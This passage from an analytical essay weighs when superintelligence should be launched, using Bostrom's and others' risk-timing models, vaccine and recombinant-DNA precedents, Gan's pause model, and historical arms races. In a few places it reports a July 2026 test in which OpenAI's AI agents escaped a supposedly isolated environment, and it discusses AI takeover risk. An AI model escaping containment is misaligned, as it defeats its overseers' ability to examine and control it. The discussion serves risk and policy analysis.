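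With the same discount rate, a 50 percent risk and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life after the launch were twice as good. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people in this example should wait until the risk fell to about 34 percent, because waiting makes them more likely to enjoy it.

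Bostrom also allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He represents this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, at a rate taken from health research. In the example above, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The launch would then go ahead at a 20.6 percent risk, about ten times the limit Aaronson set for himself. For eight billion people, that risk means more than 1.6 billion expected deaths.

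### Moving quickly and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one exists, but before it is widely deployed, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

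In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year, and 5 percent or less after that. The first 3.6 months after the capability arrives would cut the remaining risk by 30 percent, more than the 23 percent cut from the five years of work before it.

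Bostrom therefore recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If developers take the full five years to reach the capability, the best pause is 9.4 months, and they launch at a risk of 9.4 percent. If they had the capability today, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and they would launch at a risk of 10.5 percent. The slower route takes four and a half years longer and lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At the model's death rate, more than a tenth of the people alive today would die in that time.

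The advice depends on those rates, which are guesses about how research would go. It also works only if developers can study a finished superintelligence without releasing it. In the test at OpenAI in July 2026, much weaker systems escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. If a superintelligence could escape while researchers were examining it, much of the danger would come before the pause, and the years of preparation that Bostrom would skip might be needed to make that examination safe.

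Trying to delay a technology can itself do harm. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early to be useful and leave people unwilling to try again, or that research might move to secret projects. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously abrupt. Enforcement might require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent. A reader replied that many items on his list describe a pause that failed, and that a successful one would also restrict hardware and research on algorithms. That is fair, but someone deciding whether to push for a pause has to allow for the chance that it will be done badly.

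### More wealth or longer lives

The case for urgency is much weaker if AI makes people richer without making them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should keep using an AI that raises consumption (the goods and services people enjoy) by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year.

Let g be the yearly growth rate of consumption, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Using the AI for another year adds g to consumption but brings an expected loss of δv, so it is worthwhile while v is below g/δ. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, which makes v about 6. In this example g/δ is 10, so society should keep using the AI until growing wealth has raised v from 6 to 10.

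How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Consumption then has to grow about 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the acceptable chance is 2 percent.

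If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. That is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Jones says that the 1 and 2 percent figures are made up. The conclusion depends heavily on the difference between them, which no current method could measure.

Unlimited wealth would not change the answer much. When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing today is therefore 6, and even infinite consumption could not raise it above 7. People should therefore refuse any gamble on infinite wealth that carries more than a one in seven chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the limit is one in thirteen.

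Longer lives can justify a far greater risk of extinction than even infinite wealth can, because a second lifetime, unlike a second house, is worth about as much as the first. Jones writes that reduced mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Without discounting, doubling everyone's remaining years at today's standard of living would justify up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. The argument from urgency therefore depends mostly on medicine. A developer who risks extinction for economic growth has a much weaker case than Bostrom's, and that case weakens further as people get richer.

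The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare the welfare that different AI futures would bring. They consider transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work, and find that a typical person would want society to spend heavily on preventing extinction. In some cases that person would prefer that nobody build the technology at all. All of these models weigh gains against the loss of everything, so this result differs from Bostrom's mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about the benefits and dangers.

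### What an average can hide

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. A reader pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain, so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Under the break-even rule, this would be worth doing, although almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

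Bostrom replied that the rule identifies only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. His later models account for risk aversion. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

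This is a good defence of his decision to include the rule, but it does not justify the method. The later models also treat a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20 percent of people. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse, because the survivors of a partial disaster could rebuild. If the certain death of 20 percent of people would be horrifying, it is hard to see why the gamble should be welcome.

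The average also hides a conflict between old and young. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Someone aged about 80 in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying each year and, by the timing formula, would do best if the launch came as soon as the risk was below 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would provide in the model. Waiting doesn't reduce that person's life expectancy until ageing sets in, so almost any fall in the risk is worth waiting for.

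Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and may not survive a long wait. But this assumes they would receive the benefits. If only one person in ten got the new treatments, average life expectancy after a success would still be 176 years and the break-even risk 77 percent, but the other nine would face the full risk and gain nothing. A government that wants to launch early for the sake of the poor would need a credible plan to treat them.

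### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the model counts years of life and their quality but ignores most of what people care about. He expects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that they would find the question absurd. This is a guess, since he cites no survey. But refusing the bet need not be a mistake, because a person may want their children to grow up, or humanity to continue, more than they want to live to 1,000.

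In his paper, Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for her sake, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That seems right for relatives who are already alive, but no opposite wish balances the wish for humanity to survive. When a reader raised this, Bostrom said it belonged to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

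In the introduction to the online version, Bostrom writes that he had planned to study the best timing from an impersonal view as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done". He also leaves out of the paper what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion, he says that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible, complex view.

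Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Philosophers often follow one assumption to its conclusion, and doing so isn't dishonest. But a busy official may remember the abstract's claim that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting" and forget the conditions attached to it. Anyone who uses the result to defend a launch has to defend those conditions too.

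### Waiting without giving up

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone also dies, of age or disease. His reply presents a choice between building it now and never building it, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced scientists.

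His timing model does allow for delay, and under it much of this dispute is about how fast safety research progresses. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain. If the initial risk is 99 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 16 years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 35 years, and if it never falls, then under the model, as in their view, nobody should launch. The model assumes steady progress, so someone who expects safety research to make no headway for decades and then succeed would need a different one.

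People might also live longer without superintelligence, because weaker AI could speed up medical research or scientists could find treatments for ageing on their own. Suppose the capability exists, the risk is 50 percent, and research proceeds in the burst that Bostrom describes. If ordinary death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom adds that the prospect of such treatments could justify a longer pause even before they arrive. If people could confidently expect ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years.

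A reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is, although one would greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is one more reason to pause late, if at all. Most of his tables still assume no breakthrough. Any treatment for ageing that does not require superintelligence would make delay less harmful, so money spent on finding one would help people whether or not the launch is delayed.

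### Counting people who do not yet exist

Even a modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the wait. A reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. In every case in Bostrom's table, the launch moved back by at least four years.

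On a fully impersonal view, ordinary deaths matter much less to the timing because so many people could live in the future. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity's prospects first. If that chance is s a year, and safety research cuts the risk from launching superintelligence by a fraction r each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to s/(s + r). If the background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and research cuts an initial launch risk of 20 percent by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait 29 years and launch at a risk of just under 1 percent. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the best wait would be about eight years. So someone with an impersonal view can also be in a hurry, but only if they think the world is very dangerous without superintelligence.

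In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can lower the total chance of an existential catastrophe even if it temporarily raises the hazard rate. This is partly because society spends less time at each dangerous stage, so less state risk builds up.

Wealth is the other part of their explanation. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The same effect makes v rise in Jones's model. With good policy, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

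The argument is convincing for state risk, but it is a weaker case for hurrying towards superintelligence. Much of the danger there is a step risk, which launching sooner does not reduce. The benefit from wealth also depends on governments and companies turning people's wish for safety into precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work is therefore a poor reason to shorten a particular system's testing.

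### The values behind the case for delay

People who favour delay also rely on contestable values. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the standard case for delay doesn't follow from wanting as much wellbeing as possible. If only existing people matter, the many deaths that delay causes among them are a reason against it. If all future beings matter equally, human extinction need not end everything valuable, because an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, might leave many AI systems that could build a civilisation and have good lives of their own.

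On this argument, supporters of a long delay need a further claim. They might say that AI systems would have no experiences, or would fill the universe with worthless things, but nobody has shown either. They might instead say that the survival of human beings matters in itself. Many people believe that, but it is a moral view no more neutral than Bostrom's focus on people alive now.

A reader who defended Bostrom's paper raised a related objection to counting future people. The reader argued that there could be more than 10²³ of them, so giving each one significant weight would make the interests of everyone alive today negligible. The same reader thought that most people care far more about their living families than about distant generations, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. Others in the discussion disagreed. They argued that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries,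 and that few politicians would be indifferent if everyone on Earth became infertile, even if all those alive could expect to be happy.

Barnett's argument shows that nobody can settle the timing without taking a moral position, but it doesn't show that the position has to be unusual. Someone may care a great deal about the people alive today and somewhat about whether humanity continues, without counting 10²³ potential people or deciding whether machines can be happy. The reader's calculation suggests that even a small concern for humanity's continuation could justify a wait of about a decade. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is more than nine years even when only existing people count.

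## Asking what waiting would buy

Urgency justifies accepting a danger only if waiting to reduce it would do more harm than good. Suppose a programme would save 10,000 lives a month but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 10 million people, which is 100,000 expected deaths. Delaying it three months for extra safety work would lose 30,000 lives. If that work halved the chance of an accident, it would prevent 50,000 expected deaths, so the delay would be worthwhile. If it cut the chance by only a tenth, it would prevent 10,000 expected deaths, fewer than the delay would cause.

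The people in charge can sometimes avoid this trade-off. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines saved time mainly by risking money, and the biologists who first combined DNA from different species paused some experiments for a few months while they agreed on precautions.

### Risking money instead of safety

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop and approve, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review of the pandemic effort. Part of that time is spent waiting to expand production. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that manufacturers don't usually pay for this until they know that a vaccine works and regulators have approved it. The delay saves investors money when a vaccine fails, but it doesn't protect patients.

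In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed to get vaccines sooner. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials and combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. The government backed several types of vaccine in case one failed, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Not every contract put public money at risk. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* notes that the government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine.

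If a vaccine had failed its trials, its makers would have had to throw away the doses they had already produced. If early production costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of failing, the expected waste is $500 million. American agencies have valued a life at $7 million, so the spending is justified if having doses earlier saves more than about 71 people. COVID-19 had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021, so early production was clearly worth the money.

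The companies kept the most important safety steps. Each collected safety data from a small group of volunteers before starting a large trial. The first two vaccines to receive emergency authorisation, in December 2020, were about 95 percent effective, and researchers had monitored the participants for side effects for about two months.

Speed carried some medical risk. Some companies ran certain animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on data from similar vaccines. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* reports that the American institute running Moderna's first trial defended a faster approach, arguing that delay was a much greater risk than making healthy volunteers ill. Two months of monitoring also could not reveal a side effect that took a year to appear.

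A slower trial of the same size would still have missed rare side effects. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 3 in 20,000, or 1 in 6,700. Through monitoring after the trials ended, American officials found six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and they suspended its use for ten days in April 2021.

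The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* records that Moderna and government scientists took 63 days to get from a chosen sequence to the first volunteer. Money was only part of the reason for this speed. *Maintaining Warp Speed* also credits years of earlier work on mRNA technology, alongside early manufacturing, and the virus was so common that the trials soon had enough infections to analyse.

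Money could not speed up everything. Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. They were short of factories, raw materials and trained staff.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some people, give others a placebo, and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose both groups to the virus, so they need far fewer people and much less time. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* traces the debate about this method to a March 2020 proposal by Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith. They argued that replacing the final large trial with a challenge trial could bring a vaccine forward by months and save thousands of lives.

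The proposal relied on young, healthy volunteers who understood the danger. If 200 volunteers each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, the trial would have 0.04 expected deaths, far fewer than the number of lives a faster vaccine might save. Societies already let people donate a kidney to a stranger, which also carries a small risk of death. The volunteers would stay in isolation so they would not put anyone else at risk of infection.

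The objections were also serious. Doctors had no reliable treatment in the spring of 2020 and did not know the disease's long-term effects, so volunteers could not know what risks they were accepting. A vaccine that protected healthy 25-year-olds might not protect people of 80, who needed it most. A challenge trial is also too small to find uncommon side effects, so a larger safety study would still have been necessary.

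The ordinary trials finished first. Pfizer and Moderna had their main results in November 2020, while the first challenge study, in Britain, began only in March 2021 because researchers needed time to prepare the virus and win approval. It exposed 36 young adults, about half of whom became infected, none of them seriously ill. The timing does not refute the original proposal, because in March 2020 some people feared that the virus would be under control before a large trial could finish, and in that case a challenge trial would have been much more useful. But doses were so scarce in early 2021 that earlier proof that a vaccine worked would have saved fewer lives than the length of the delay suggests.

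### A pause to agree on precautions

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to bacterial DNA. Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As AI Impacts recounts, other scientists persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. In 1974 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). Biologists complied, although they disagreed about whether the pause was necessary.

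The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed to let most of the research resume under rules that became stricter as the possible danger increased. The least dangerous experiments required only ordinary good laboratory practice. More dangerous ones required safety cabinets and rooms kept at low pressure so that air flowed inward, and the most dangerous permitted experiments required airlocks and treatment of the exhaust air. Experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes remained off limits.

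The rules also called for biological containment, which means working with organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and colleagues soon bred a strain of *E. coli* that depended on chemicals absent from the human gut. This gave a second defence, because bacteria that escaped through a worker's mistake would probably die. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, adopted guidelines based on the Asilomar rules and required its grant holders to follow them.

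Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and officials gradually relaxed the guidelines. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had "overestimated the risks", but that caution was sensible because they had no data. In 2015 he said that most committee members had privately thought there was little or no risk, although nobody could say it was zero. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, came to regard it as a mistake.

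Berg's defence is the better one. The moratorium held up some experiments for seven months, and no patients were waiting for a treatment that was ready to use. If the fears had been right, an organism that spread outside the laboratory might have been impossible to recall. The months of waiting produced little evidence about the danger, but they gave scientists time to agree on conditions for collecting it safely. Once they had that evidence, they could loosen the rules. The guidelines lasted for years, so they probably slowed research more than the moratorium did.

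### Learning before building

The biologists knew how to use a pause because they already understood how to seal a laboratory and weaken a bacterium, but AI developers do not know how much protection a year of safety research would give them. Economists use "safety productivity" to mean how much a given amount of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan asks how high it would have to be for a regulator to keep two promises at once.

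The two promises are a ceiling on the hazard rate and a 12-month deadline, which represents the lead over a rival. The model covers the same period as the AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit, from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, fairly close to the example's 1 percent per company.

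The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety research, the most advanced AI in the model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month merely by operating, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within one month. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2 multiplied by itself 5.8 times is about 57.
3. If the developers devote all their computing power to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. All of the halvings together take 17.2 months.
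4. The developers have 18 months plus the 12 that the deadline allows, or 30 in total, so there appears to be enough time.

If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the halvings take 34 months and the developer can't keep both promises under any plan. The lowest productivity that could work is 17.2/30, or 57 percent of the assumed value. The true minimum is higher, because a developer that uses all its computing power for safety research has none left to build the AI.

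Gan's solution is for developers to first spend 12 months putting all their computing power into safety research and making no stronger AI. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the year they have four times as much. They can then repeat the original 18 months of development with one eighth of their computing power instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety.

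This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, but because services improve so quickly, they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services. Better evidence would reduce this loss. A regulator who knew that research was at least as productive as assumed could keep both promises with seven and a half months of learning and a loss of 4.1 percent, though the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

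The low risk comes more from the plan than from the ceiling. Under the plan, the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months and reaches it only at the end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers an approach that requires less sacrifice and is closer to the vaccine programme. It moves computing power from customers to safety research early on, without changing the dates of AI advances. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. Developers would give up revenue, and the remaining risk would still be very high.

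### What the model assumes

The main inputs are assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year's lead from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would bring the risk to 40 percent, the level the group thought regulation could achieve.

The assumed productivity follows from those two percentages. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. The AI that already exists adds 0.018 during the pause, so the research has to bring the rest down to 0.493, about 36 percent of its original level. Doing that in 12 months means cutting all later hazard by 8.3 percent each month. The model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would help, because Gan assumed that it would. It is useful for showing how much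 less productive the research could be before the promises became impossible to keep.

The thresholds of 57 and 69 percent stay the same whether the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling to match. They depend more on whether research on today's AI still applies to later systems. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the time the most advanced AI arrives, the plan needs higher productivity than assumed.

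Slowing down can add to the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting computing power so that AI development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points through added state risk. A 12-month pause that starts in month 15 raises it by nearly eight points. But a pause at the very start lowers it by almost five points even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. That benefit would disappear if a rapid advance were much more dangerous than a slow one, which is why the AI Futures Project worries about large amounts of unused computing power at the end of a pause.

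People also disagree about when to pause. The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in development, when the risk is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, when it would cut the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. Waiting helps only if stronger AI makes safety research much more productive and older findings lose their value. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is about nine months in, but the risk is then 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent from pausing immediately. In the main scenario, a pause that starts after month 16.7 increases the risk. Gan's figures therefore suggest that pausing too late is a worse mistake than pausing too early.

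### Whether a year is enough

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei writes that this "made little sense" at the time, because the systems could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, and so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He argues that today's models offer almost endless insight into how AI goes wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

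The argument is plausible. Researchers can now investigate incidents like the one in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test, and nobody could have examined such an incident in 2023. But the argument applies only to technical research. Amodei also values a slowdown because it would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and people could have used that time in 2023 as well. Researchers also can't tell how quickly their findings will reduce the danger just from having more to study.

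Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. Lifland also reads Amodei as implying that the United States could achieve this alone, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so.

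Some of this disagreement may come from the difference between "greatly reduce" and "very small". Gan's model can show how large the difference is. Suppose developers put all their computing power into safety research for a time, then build AI at the original speed, and would have faced a 75 percent risk without the wait. If research lowers the hazard at a rate m each month, a wait of t months leaves a cumulative hazard of:

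H = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−mt))/m + 1.386 × e^(−mt)

The first part is the danger from existing AI during the wait, and the second is the danger from everything that comes later. At Gan's assumed productivity, m is 0.236. The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), at that productivity and at lower ones.

| Wait | Assumed productivity | Half as productive | A quarter as productive |
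|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 10% | 31% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 2% | 8% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2% | 4% |

On these figures, Amodei is right that waiting a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, unless safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. Lifland is also right that the remaining risk might still not be very small. Even a ten-year wait leaves a 1 percent risk, thousands of times the three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly accepted for the atomic bomb. Almost all of that 1 percent comes from AI that already exists when the wait begins, so to lower it, developers would have to restrict or withdraw that AI as well as delay its successors.

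The table assumes that every month of research removes the same fraction of the danger, which may be wrong. Researchers might make little progress for years and then find a method that works, or they might solve the easy problems and get stuck on the hard ones. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that an AI capable of serious harm is safe. If so, developers have no reliable way to tell how far a year of research has lowered the risk.

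Time can also be useful without a scientific breakthrough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the period of fastest progress by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish stronger and more lasting controls. As at Asilomar, the delay would mainly produce rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that after any full halt, development may resume in a worse position than before. A temporary delay is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if the people who ask for it can say what they expect to have finished by the end.

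Gan's 12-month deadline would rule out every wait of more than a year in the table. Lifland accepts that the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, and concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement.

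## Checking the claim that a rival will do it anyway

Gan's 12-month deadline exists only because the leading developer has a rival. According to the race argument, caution by one side is useless or even harmful, because a competitor will take the same risk anyway. American scientists and officials reasoned this way about the atomic bomb and ballistic missiles, and AI developers do so now. The argument could excuse almost any danger, so it deserves careful checking. It has four premises, which need different evidence:

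| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A rival is trying to build the same thing | Money, staff and materials committed to that goal, as well as a motive |
| The rival is close | An estimate of how soon it would catch up if the leader slowed down |
| The rival would be more dangerous if it finished first | A comparison of both sides' precautions and intentions by someone outside the race |
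| The rival would carry on if the leader slowed down | Its response to a real slowdown, or to an offer that both sides could verify |

The argument works only if all four claims are true. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 41 percent confident of all four. The evidence can also go out of date, because rivals change their plans.

### The German bomb

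German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield describes how this fear led scientists who hated the idea of nuclear weapons to campaign for an American bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American national income.

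Germany gave up on a wartime atomic bomb gradually, rather than through a single decision by Hitler. The army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late. Belfield, relying mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, writes that Hitler decided against a full programme that June. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere, although this detail comes largely from Speer's memoirs. Physicists continued small-scale reactor work until 1945.

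By early 1944 British intelligence believed that the Germans were doing only small-scale nuclear research, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was far from building a bomb.

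Starting the atomic bomb project in 1941 was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists and an active research programme, and the Allies could not tell how far it had progressed. But by the end of 1944 Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later said that he had joined because of Germany and had failed to reconsider when Germany was beaten.

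The work also had other purposes by then. The United States was still fighting Japan, it had spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb, and some officials wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. Japan had no serious bomb programme, so nobody was racing the Americans when they tested theirs. The war with Japan may have been a good reason to finish the bomb, but it was a different reason and called for a new decision about the risks.

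Belfield suggests that the scientists' campaign may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. This is hard to establish, because British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be built during the war, and their report also influenced the US government. But the Manhattan Project clearly helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies copied its secrets and which tested its own bomb in 1949.

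### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies came to expect the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 or sooner. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, so the United States rushed to build its own missiles.

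Ellsberg, who was working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Soviets had exactly four such missiles in 1961, when the Americans had about forty. The official American estimate that September was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. This makes Ellsberg's ten-to-one ratio doubtful, but even by that estimate the Americans were ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". A rival's boasts are poor evidence of how far along it is, because it may gain from being feared.

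Acting on a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can help start a real race. The Soviets had a missile programme, but they had decided against the rapid build-up that the Americans were trying to match. Belfield estimates that the American effort made large missile forces arrive about five years earlier than they otherwise would have. The Soviets then began building up too.

Belfield chose these cases because the beliefs were mistaken, so they don't show how often such beliefs are wrong. Belfield also notes errors in the other direction, such as an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. They took four years after the war. And a rival may carry on even when the other side stops. The United States gave up its biological weapons after 1969, but the Soviet Union built the largest such programme in history, partly because it assumed that the Americans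 would cheat on the treaty banning them.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

If both sides would suffer in a catastrophe, it might seem that a terrible enough one would make them stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a simple game to argue that it might not. Two countries compete to deploy an AI that would give the winner overwhelming power. Let π be the chance that it is safe, V the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, and D the loss that each country suffers in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the winner takes everything:

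- Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Coming second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But if neither country deployed, each would get zero, and deploying is better than that only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Racing therefore makes both countries worse off than restraint would, yet still looks rational to each, when:

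I/π < V < [I + (1 − π)D]/π

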